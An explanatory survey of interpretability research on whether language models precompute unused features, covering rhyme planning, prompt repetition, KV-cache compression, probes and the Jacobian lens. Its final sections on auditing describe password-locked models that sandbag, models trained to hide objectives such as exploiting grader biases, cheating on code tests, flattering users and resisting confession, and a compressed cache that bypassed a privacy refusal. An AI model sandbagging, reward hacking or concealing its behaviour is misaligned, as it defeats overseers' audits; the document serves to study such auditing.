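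Planning a later word sometimes helps a model predict the next token. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". Of the Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, the two smallest always predicted "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Deleting the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Direct learning can explain such features, because they improve the next prediction.

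#### Where the rhyme comes from

A model can prepare a rhyming word further in advance. Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a candidate rhyme at the end of the first line of a couplet and writes the second line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested open models from three families to see how common this is. In the larger models, a probe at the line break predicted the last word of the second line much better than probes at the following words did. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

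Ma and Rui then replaced the vectors at the line break, or at the last word of the first line, with vectors from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they did this at every layer.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

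Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break, where five attention heads had copied most of the rhyme information from the last word. The other models used the lazy strategy of going back to the last word when they needed the rhyme. Rhyme information could be decoded at their line breaks, but they didn't use it. Ma and Rui suggest that it may be there simply because the line break attends strongly to the word before it. These results rest on five pairs of prompts, but a larger test with a different method showed the same pattern.

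*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they added a vector for a different rhyme at one position in the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. However, they used whichever position worked best for each model, and this could be the last word. Changing the vector there is close to changing the word in the prompt, so success doesn't show that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance.

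Maar and colleagues also gave each model only the second line of its couplet, without the last word, and asked it to finish the line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the line must have led towards it. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen3. When they pushed a model towards a new rhyme, the line it wrote led towards that rhyme no more than the original line did. The largest models did sometimes prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

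The evidence on reasoning is similar. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens as a model wrote out its reasoning. The probes' top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps, but not for later ones. They could predict further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

### Valid answers that the model does not give

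A model that writes one answer may still carry information about others. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a network. Each prompt listed the network's connections in random order, including those for two correct paths and for a decoy path that shared no points with either.

The researchers reduced the model's activity over the whole prompt to one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for each path. They then calculated the mutual information between the activity codes and the path codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Among the problems the model solved, they compared the correct path it didn't take with the decoy.

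| Task | Accuracy | Information about the unused correct path, relative to the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with 4 points | 92% | 7.60 |
| Paths with 6 points | 60% | 1.45 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model contained no more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. The decoy was also in the prompt, so reading the connections can't by itself explain a ratio above 1. The model seems to have computed something about both solutions before it wrote either. Training that also rewards predictions several tokens ahead gave ratios of 6.29 and 1.82, so it didn't consistently strengthen the effect.

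Of the planning studies, this one comes closest to showing a library from which the model uses only a part. But the start and the goal were the same two points in every prompt, so the model had the question before it processed the first connection. Any search for a route between them is likely to find both correct paths. A better test of the hypothesis would name the goal only after the list of connections. The model would then have to compute routes to many possible goals in advance or compute a route only after the goal was named. The study also measured only whether information was present, so we don't know whether the model could use the second path if something blocked the first.

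How far ahead the model prepared depended on the task. In artificial sentences built from grammatical rules, the model's activity on the prompt carried information about its later states, but this information fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. On the path task, it stayed high for points in the middle of the route. For short paths, it was higher for the second middle point than for the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

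### Predictable needs and open questions

Most of these results concern cases where the model can predict what it will need later. A couplet needs a rhyme, and Conditioned Majority always ends with the same question. Preparing for an unknown question is harder to learn because each prepared feature helps less often. Suppose one in a thousand mentions of Bergen is followed by a question about its country, and having "in Norway" ready lowers the loss on the answer by 2. The average benefit is then 0.002 per mention. A feature that lowers the loss on the next token by 0.01 at every mention has five times the average benefit, and the two features may compete for the same capacity.

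The sine task shows that training can reward computing features that usually go unused, and the Othello results suggest that it does so for a whole set of features when the input doesn't yet determine which of them will be needed. But each network learned only one narrow task. One could extend the sine task so that a later token selects one of a thousand functions, then count how many of them the network computes in advance. If it computed only the most common ones, a broad set of precomputed features in a language model would need another explanation.

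Circuit sharing can produce features that the next token does not need. In the Majority task, the fifth token carries a feature that no later step requires. The feature is there mainly because the same weights are useful at the tenth token. A language model has far more opportunities to share circuits, and the facts it retrieves at a person's name may be an example. An unused feature is therefore not in itself evidence of speculation, even if training clearly produced it.

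The gradient split, like myopic training, provides little evidence about the layerwise version of the hypothesis. If the XOR of "Alice" and "not" improved next-token prediction in a few training texts, the split would count the feature as direct learning, even though it is useless in most texts where it appears.

Features that arise through circuit sharing can still help answer a later question, because attention can read them like any others. A model could therefore have a broad set of features available before the question appears, as the hypothesis predicts, even if training never rewarded it for preparing them.

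## What models gain from seeing the question first or the prompt twice

A model's answers show how far the features it computed before seeing the question suffice. If a passage's vectors already contained everything that later questions need, in a form that later positions could use, the model should gain little from reading the question first. It should also gain little from reading the prompt twice, which places the second copy of the passage after the first copy of the question. Methods that delete part of the KV cache to save memory provide another test, because some of them must choose what to keep before the question arrives.

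### Writing the prompt twice

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the same prompt twice in a single input. If the prompt is a passage followed by a question, every position in the second copy can attend to the question in the first, so the model can compute features of the passage that are relevant to the question.

They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all available by early 2025, on five standard benchmarks in science, general knowledge and mathematics, and on two list tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, with the question before the answer options and then after them, which made 70 combinations of model and test. When they asked the models not to reason in text, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 combinations and never significantly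 reduced it. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, we would expect only about seven significant results, split roughly evenly between gains and losses.

Repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as one would expect from the causal mask. One question asks which of four combinations is a mixture and which are compounds. With the options first, the model processes "oxygen and nitrogen in air" before it has read that this distinction matters. If the question comes first, the model can already use the distinction when it processes the options, so a second copy adds less.

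Repeating the prompt produced one of the largest gains on a task that lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. A name's place in the list depends only on what comes before it, so the model could have numbered the names as it read them, even with the causal mask. Evidently it had no such number ready in a form that the final position could use.

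A second copy also gives the model twice as many positions at which to compute. As a control, Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts to the same length with full stops, which did not improve accuracy. This rules out length alone as the explanation, but full stops add no content for the model to process. A stricter control would repeat only the passage and put the question at the end, so that the model processes both copies before the question. If repeating the whole prompt still gave better results, the difference would probably come from having the question before the second copy of the passage.

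When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made a significant difference in only six of 28 tests, with five gains and one loss. Models that reason in text often begin by restating parts of the prompt. Because the restated words come after the question, they provide some of the same benefit as a second copy.

### Repeating only part of the prompt

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant benefit from repeating only the question. They gave five models 500 questions from each of three reading datasets and wrote each question one, three or five times. In their standard prompt, all the copies follow the passage, so the causal mask gives no reason to expect a gain.

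Their prompts with the question both before and after the passage are more informative, because the model can use the question while processing the passage and can still use the passage while processing the final question. Averaged over the five models and three datasets, accuracy was 73.1% with these prompts, compared with 73.7% when the question came only at the end. Most models scored above 90% on SQuAD, which left little room for improvement. But on HotPotQA, where an answer requires facts from several places in the text, the two averages were also close, at 56.0% and 56.2%.

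For factual questions about a passage, vectors computed without the question therefore seem to be about as useful as vectors computed with it. We would expect this from a model with a good library of precomputed features, but also from a lazy model, which would gain nothing from seeing the question early.

Repeating a whole prompt doesn't always help either. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and developed a method that repeats only the tokens hardest for the model to predict. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B.

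| Benchmark | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Prompt plus 15% of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| MedQA | 47.5% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| SciQ | 90.3% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 87.3% | 85.5% |

The drop on MMLU is unlikely to be chance, because the benchmark has about 14,000 questions. Gemma 4 also lost 1.1 points on it, while Llama 3.2 gained 0.7. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt can hurt performance. Their models were also much smaller than most of those in the earlier study, which may make them worse at handling a redundant copy of the prompt. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since a half-point drop like the one on MMLU-Pro might well have counted as a tie in the earlier study.

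Partial repetition gained 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.6 for full repetition. A small network chooses which tokens to repeat using vectors from an intermediate layer, so a question that comes after the passage can't affect which of the passage's words are repeated. But the repeated words come after the question, so the model can use the question when it processes them. On ARC-Challenge, repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less, which is further evidence that the benefit doesn't come from length alone. However, part of the gain may come from the instruction to pay attention to the repeated tokens, which the method adds before them.

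When the researchers processed a full second copy and then deleted the first copy from the cache, average accuracy fell to 64.4%, below the 66.9% for a single copy. The second copy can't replace the first, even though it was processed with access to the question. This may be because many attention heads rely on the first tokens of a text, which this deletion removes.

Full repetition helped less with longer texts. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks that includes finding facts hidden in long texts, full repetition raised Qwen's accuracy from 80.0% to 82.3% with 8,000 tokens but left it at 72.3% with 16,000. A second copy of a long document may help the model use the question but also make the relevant sentence harder to find.

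### Moving the question to the front

Putting the question before the passage usually makes a model's answers worse, even though the model no longer has to compute features for many possible questions. Ok and Lee tested 21 open models on four multiple-choice reading datasets. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the question and options first.

When the passage comes last, the vectors at each option can't reflect whether the passage supports it, so the model has to use the final position to compare all the options with the evidence. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, and copying the options' vectors from the passage-first prompt into the question-first prompt raised it by 6.0. Reasoning in text, which adds positions that can attend to the whole prompt, roughly halved the accuracy difference between the two orders. In Gemini 3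 Flash, it reduced the difference from 11.8 points to 2.0.

Putting the passage before the question also helps when there are no answer options. On SQuAD, ten models averaged an F1 score of 61.2 with the passage first and 49.5 with the question first. F1 measures the overlap between the model's words and the reference answer. Without the passage, the models scored 17.3, so they used it in both orders. Adding four irrelevant passages lowered the scores to 39.9 with the passage first and 24.7 with the question first. The question's vectors apparently benefit more from the passage than the passage's vectors do from the question.

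Results from other kinds of network also support the causal-mask explanation, some more strongly than others. Ok and Lee report that the order of passage and question makes almost no difference for BERT and similar models, whose positions can read in both directions. But these models scored only 21% to 24% on questions with four options, about what guessing would give, so any effect of order would have been hard to see. Dream, a language model that also reads in both directions, is better evidence, because its base version scored 77.6% with the passage first and 78.0% with the question first.

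Familiarity with the prompt format may also explain part of the effect. Exams and instruction data often put the passage first, so a model may have seen that order more often in training. Ok and Lee rejected this explanation because instruction-tuned models showed nearly the same difference as base models, and because five worked examples in the question-first format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points on average. But base models also learn from text in which questions usually follow passages, and the examples raised one small Qwen model's accuracy by 11 points. Forgetting is a less likely cause, since the models could repeat the options 94.7% of the time with the question first, slightly more often than with the passage first.

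The size of this effect therefore doesn't measure how good the library is. Models can use an early question, as the match flags in Llama 3.3 70B show, but in reading comprehension they gain more from having the question near the end. Putting the question in both places avoids this trade-off, and when Shaier and colleagues did so, the early question made almost no difference.

### Choosing what to keep without the question

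A KV cache can take up more memory than the model itself. Qwen2.5-14B's parameters occupy 28 gigabytes, while its cache for a text of 120,000 tokens occupies 33 gigabytes (Kim, Kim et al., 2025, *KVzip*). To save memory, compression methods delete cache entries. Each entry is the key and value that one position stores for one group of attention heads.

SnapKV, a widely used method, keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last few dozen tokens of the prompt. If the prompt ends with the question, these are the entries the question attends to most. But a service that compresses a contract once and then answers many questions about it has to delete entries before any question arrives. When Kim and colleagues compressed passages for one question and reused the result for others, accuracy dropped sharply.

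Their own method, KVzip, instead keeps the entries that the model needs to repeat the document:

1. Process the document and store its full cache.
2. Add an instruction to repeat the document, followed by the document itself, and run the model on this text.
3. Score each original entry by the highest attention weight it receives during this run.
4. Delete the entries with the lowest scores.

The idea is that if a model can reproduce a document from a cache, that cache should also be enough to answer questions about the document. Keeping 30% of the entries preserved nearly full accuracy on most of 12 benchmarks. Some tasks with repetitive documents needed only 10%, but one retrieval task lost accuracy even at 30%.

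KVzip is slow because it processes the document again. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) estimates most of KVzip's scores from queries and keys the model has already computed, and matches KVzip's accuracy when deleting 50% to 90% of the cache. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) reprocesses only the tokens marked as informative by a test that needs less compute. With 2% of the cache left, it beat the next best method by more than 40 percentage points on RULER with Qwen3-8B. Poor results without the question may therefore come more from keeping the wrong entries than from a lack of useful information in the cache.

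### The same cache size with and without the question

*Ada-KV* (2024) compares both situations on LongBench, a set of 16 tasks whose documents average about 6,700 words. Llama-3.1-8B scores 49.2 with its full cache. The table shows its scores with SnapKV and with StreamingLLM, which always keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

| Entries kept per head | SnapKV with question | SnapKV without | StreamingLLM with question | StreamingLLM without |
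|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.0 | 26.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 |
| 512 | 46.8 | 31.2 | 41.4 | 27.7 |
| 1,024 | 47.8 | 37.6 | 42.6 | 30.7 |
| 2,048 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 36.1 |

With 1,024 entries per head, SnapKV preserves 97% of the full score when the question is available during compression and 76% when it isn't. This gain may not come from selecting more relevant entries, because StreamingLLM, which never selects entries by relevance, improves about as much when the question is available.

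The timing of the question likely explains the difference. If the question is present during compression, its positions attend to the whole document before the method deletes any entries. Their own entries then hold information from the document, and both methods keep those entries because they are recent. If the question arrives after compression, its positions can attend only to the entries that remain. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from letting the question attend to the full document once, and only part of it from a better choice of entries.

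Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) separate these effects better in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*. They compared each method with the best of three simple rules, including StreamingLLM, and gave the rules the same access to the question. This should cancel most of the benefit that all methods share. On RULER, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, SnapKV scored 13.2 points above the best simple rule with the question and 6.6 points below it without the question. So on these tasks, seeing the question helps SnapKV choose which cache entries to keep.

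In the hardest retrieval test, Luo and colleagues deleted 90% of the cache of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 99.3% with its full cache. KeyDiff, which ignores the question and keeps the entries whose keys differ most from the average key, beat the simple rules by 18.3 and 17.1 points.

| Method | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 7.7% | 23.0% |
| TOVA, which uses attention from the last token | 26.0% | 50.0% |
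| KeyDiff | 66.3% | not stated |

KeyDiff did better without the question than the other two did with it. RULER suits KeyDiff unusually well, because the hidden facts stand out from the repetitive filler around them. On LongBench, other methods matched or beat it. A method that works without the question on one kind of document may rely on a property of those documents, in which case it may not predict what readers will ask about other kinds.

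Predicting the question directly seems hard. Expected Attention scores entries by estimating future queries, normally from text that already includes the question. *VarRate* (2026) reports that Expected Attention lost 21.68 points when the question was absent during compression, more than any other method in the comparison.

### How much of the cache one question uses

Even with these complications, answering one question seems to need only a small part of a document's cache. Kim and colleagues compared two questions about the same passage on a Catholic university. One was about whom the Virgin Mary appeared to at Lourdes, and the other was about what stood in front of the main building. The model attended strongly to largely different cache entries for the two questions, but when it repeated the passage, it attended to most of both sets. This is a single example, but it explains why a cache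 compressed for one question works badly for others.

*TokenGate* (Patel, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) put the question before the document and trained a small network to discard most of the document's tokens partway through the model's layers. In one example, the upper layers processed only 256 of about 5,000 document tokens, and the model correctly gave a film director's birthplace. However, the lower layers had processed the whole document and could have moved information from the discarded tokens into the remaining ones. Training also adapted the model to work with fewer tokens, so an ordinary model may use more of them.

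Entries that receive little attention individually can still matter together, because an attention head adds up many small contributions. Counting only the entries with high scores therefore underestimates what a question uses. *ResKV* (Zhan, Chen and Shang, 2026) uses part of the memory to store averages of groups of deleted entries. With the same total number of entries, this improved all 32 LongBench results in the paper's main tables and 63 of 64 on RULER.

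None of these methods counts features. A method may discard an entry that holds only the words of an irrelevant sentence, which even a model that does no speculative computation has to store in case someone asks about them. It may also keep an entry that contains dozens of features when the question uses only one. High compression therefore shows that most of the stored text is irrelevant to a given question, but not that the model computed many unused features about it.

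Cache entries that a model doesn't need for repeating a text can still affect what it does with that text. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt containing a person's phone number and asked for the number. The model refused with its full cache, but gave the number after KVzip reduced the cache to 40%. The deleted entries may have carried something like "this is private information", which the model doesn't need in order to copy the digits. Alternatively, deleting so much of the cache might have weakened the refusal in a more general way, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

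## What unused features mean for audits of hidden capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators audit language models for abilities and tendencies that don't appear in ordinary answers. If a model computes features in advance, an auditor who looks inside it will find many features with no visible effect on its behaviour and will have to judge which of them belong to a hidden ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it produces good answers across inputs typical of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do this. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary can't show that a model knows French. A capability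 is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. These definitions make it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might work.

### Four explanations of a successful probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can find bugs in code. The model has never pointed one out, but a probe on its activations distinguishes buggy code from correct code. The probe's result could have any of four explanations.

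| Situation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is absent | The faulty programs happened to be longer, and the probe reads length | The probe fails on programs of equal length |
| The model computes the ingredients but never combines them | It represents that a list has ten items and that a loop runs eleven times, but doesn't compare the two | No prompt produces a report of the fault, but a little training does |
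| The model uses the feature on other inputs | It uses the fault when someone asks for a review, but not for a summary | Changing the feature alters reviews and leaves summaries alone |
| The model uses the feature but withholds it | It avoids the faulty function in its own code without saying why | Changing the feature alters the code it writes |

Speculative precomputation would produce many intermediate results that the model does not combine and many features that matter only on other inputs. Neither is a sign of concealment, so an auditor who treats every unused feature as a concealed ability would raise many false alarms.

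A model that computes the features a capability needs but doesn't combine them lacks that capability as Greenblatt and colleagues define it. However, someone who can retrain the model might add the capability with little training. In the circuit from *Compressed Computation*, for example, the same neurons support any logical function of two inputs, and only the readout weights differ. An audit should account for this possibility if the model's weights are public, but can ignore it if people can reach the model only through prompts.

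### Why XOR features should break probes

Marks found that LLaMA-2-13B represents exclusive-ors (XORs) of unrelated features, and he saw this as a serious problem for audits. If XORs were as prominent as ordinary features, a probe trained on one kind of text should fail on another.

Suppose an auditor trains a probe for whether a statement is true, using only statements about geography. Let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be 1 for geography and −1 for any other subject. In this coding the product ab carries the same information as the XOR, because it is −1 exactly when a and b differ. Suppose the model represents a along a direction u with length 1, and ab along a perpendicular direction v with length s:

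h = a·u + s·ab·v

(The model also represents b itself, but b is constant in the training data, so the probe can ignore it.)

During training b is always 1, so ab equals a. True and false statements then differ along the combined direction u + s·v, and the probe learns to use that direction. A true statement about geography gets the score

(u + s·v) · (u + s·v) = 1 + s²

For a true statement about another subject, ab has the opposite sign, and the score becomes

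(u + s·v) · (u − s·v) = 1 − s²

False statements get the same scores with a minus sign. If s is 1, every statement outside geography scores zero and the probe does no better than chance. If s is 0.5, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.75, which is still on the correct side of zero. The last two columns below add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| Length of the XOR (s) | Score in training | Score after b flips | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after b flips |
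|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 99.5% | 71.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

As the XOR becomes more prominent, accuracy rises on the training subject and falls elsewhere. A high score on held-out statements of the same kind therefore doesn't show that accuracy will hold on other subjects, and can even come from the component that later causes the failure.

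#### The reply from salience

In practice, probes often keep working on new text, though less well the more it differs from the training text. This is probably because the XORs Marks found were less salient than ordinary features, which corresponds to a small s. His truth probe behaved as the formula predicts for a mixture of weak and strong interactions. When he trained it on statements beginning with "Alice", it worked on those beginning with "Bob", but it transferred less well from affirmative statements to negated ones, where the XOR with truth is meaningful.

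Salience doesn't remove the problem entirely, because many faint XORs can add up. Suppose 100 properties are constant in the training data and the XOR of each with truth has length 0.1. The training score is then 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. If all 100 properties flip, the score falls to 0, as it would with one XOR of length 1. If a random half of them flip, the XORs' contributions roughly cancel and the score falls only to about 1. A modest change of subject should therefore do little harm, but a completely different kind of text might do a lot.

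If b varies in the training data independently of a, the product ab no longer predicts a, and the probe learns u alone. Marks doubted that this remedy would be enough, because the auditor would have to vary every property the model represents. Shah thought the problem was less novel and compared it to an agent that learns a game in which monsters are nearly always present and keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone. Marks replied that a researcher can fix that case by making shields useless during training, but can't do the same for arbitrary combinations of features.

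An auditor can estimate the danger by testing the probe on varied text. If the average score on new text is a fraction r of the training score, and the XOR is the only cause of the drop, then s = √((1 − r)/(1 + r)). For example, if the score falls to 60% of its training value, s is 0.5. If other differences in the text also weaken the feature, this estimate is an upper bound on s.

### Controls for a successful probe

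Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that learn a task by themselves. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train a second probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, this probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random labels. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, most of its success could come from memorising words. An equivalent check in an audit of programs would label each function name "faulty" or "correct" at random and measure how well a probe predicts the labels.

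Random labels can't reveal whether activations contain information that the model doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense didn't help with the task. Probes could still detect the property. Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes detected such properties with well above chance accuracy even when the properties varied randomly.

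A probe can therefore pass the random-label test even if the model never uses the information it detects. Experiments with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, show how much a feature's presence and its use can differ.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It translates a vector from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues is a version of the Jacobian lens for names.

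For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the vector at position t affects the final-layer vector at the same position and every later one. They average this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = mean of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The result is one matrix per layer. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they apply the matrix and then the network's own output step:

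lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)·h))

Here W converts a final-layer vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling the network applies before that step. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it used the same directions as the last one. A vector can push towards a word for reasons specific to one prompt, so averaging over many prompts leaves its general tendency.

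The formula also assigns each token a direction in every layer. A researcher can therefore swap one word for another inside the network, leave the rest of the vector unchanged, and see what changes. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

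#### Present on every task, used on some

One experiment separates a feature's presence from its use. The Anthropic team gave the model short passages in a language the text never names, such as Spanish, and set four kinds of task. The lens found the language's name at similar rates in all four. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the vectors at the question.

| Task | Effect of the exchange |
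|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | The model goes on in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | No change |

The pattern held across eight passages. A researcher who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the model doesn't use the feature, although the feature determines the answer to other questions about the same text.

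Another result shows that even a very accurate probe can mislead, because most of what it reads can have little direct influence on the answer. The researchers took 90 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step and fitted a probe for that step without using the lens. They split each probe's direction into a part made of lens directions, which explained about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Exchanging the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering through the lens directions.

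#### What the lens leaves out

The lens covers only a small part of a model's activity. At a typical position in the middle layers, around 25 lens directions are active, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's output is mostly unintelligible, so it is a poor tool for examining early features, and a word's absence there is little evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature. The lens also lists only single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name may appear in fragments or not at all.

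Independent assessments differ on how much the J-lens adds. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes it as a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens that takes little compute, but says it shows which variables a model holds, not how the model computes them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the two lenses on small, old models. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This doesn't contradict the causal results on much larger models, but an auditor can't assume that the J-lens is better on every network.

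### Models with a password

The best way to judge an auditing method is to try it on a model whose hidden capability the researchers know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

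For tasks with long answers, further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so such a large improvement is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

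The method was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models improved beyond that model but often remained far below their full ability. This matters for any skill at which a model is better than its auditors. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. It often recovered most of the ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that almost never found a correct solution, so training had few correct answers to reinforce.

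The password lock was fairly simple. Small transformers that had the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those that acquired it later. A capability that stays hidden for natural reasons may also depend on the prompt in more complicated ways than whether it contains a password.

These experiments are also a limited guide to unused features. The researchers knew that each model had the complete ability, because the password brought it out. In an ordinary model, a few demonstrations might also succeed by connecting ingredients that the model had never combined, so rapid improvement doesn't show that the model was withholding an ability. As a control, the auditor can train an earlier version of the model, or a similar model, on the same demonstrations. If that model improves just as fast, the result is weak evidence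 of anything specific to the model under audit. Auditors can also search again for a prompt that works without training, now that they know what the answers look like.

### Auditing exercises

In more recent exercises, the hidden property is usually a tendency or a piece of knowledge, not a skill. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. In one, which Marks helped run, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

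The Anthropic team later applied the Jacobian lens to the model with the concealed objective, which was to exploit biases in the automated graders used in its training. When they read the vectors at the start of each response, the words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, or when the team used the logit lens instead. In this case, a feature that seemed useless for the answer did point to the concealed objective. But the researchers knew which two words to count, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not.

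A second model shows that a suspicious word doesn't prove a model has learned the behaviour it suggests. This model was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent on ordinary programming requests after the document training alone. They became more prominent once the model had learned to cheat, and less so after safety training. An auditor who saw them after the document training would have found a trace of what the model had read, and perhaps a warning of how it might develop, but the model didn't yet have a habit of cheating.

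#### Prompts against internal tools

*AuditBench* makes a broader comparison, using 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and extra training makes it unlikely to admit it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

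| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, in many varied contexts | 53.2% |
| The model continues answers that someone else began, in many varied cases | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all collect varied samples of the model's output without examining its internals. Their advantage came largely from an auxiliary model that generated the variety, since the same techniques without it did no better than ordinary chat.

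Tools that inspect a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and its training against confession was milder. They lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points when that training was stronger. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall.

Part of the difficulty is turning a feature into a hypothesis. One model wrote programs that only reproduced the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to this behavior, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. The agent did better with a model biased against AI regulation. Without features about regulation and criticism of government, it identified the bias in one of 16 runs. With them, it identified the bias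 in eight, and confirmed it by asking the model about specific policies. A stronger agent might make such connections more often, so these figures partly depend on the agent's ability.

#### Features of the input and features of the decision

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found a reason why internal readouts help so little. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour, price and year. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

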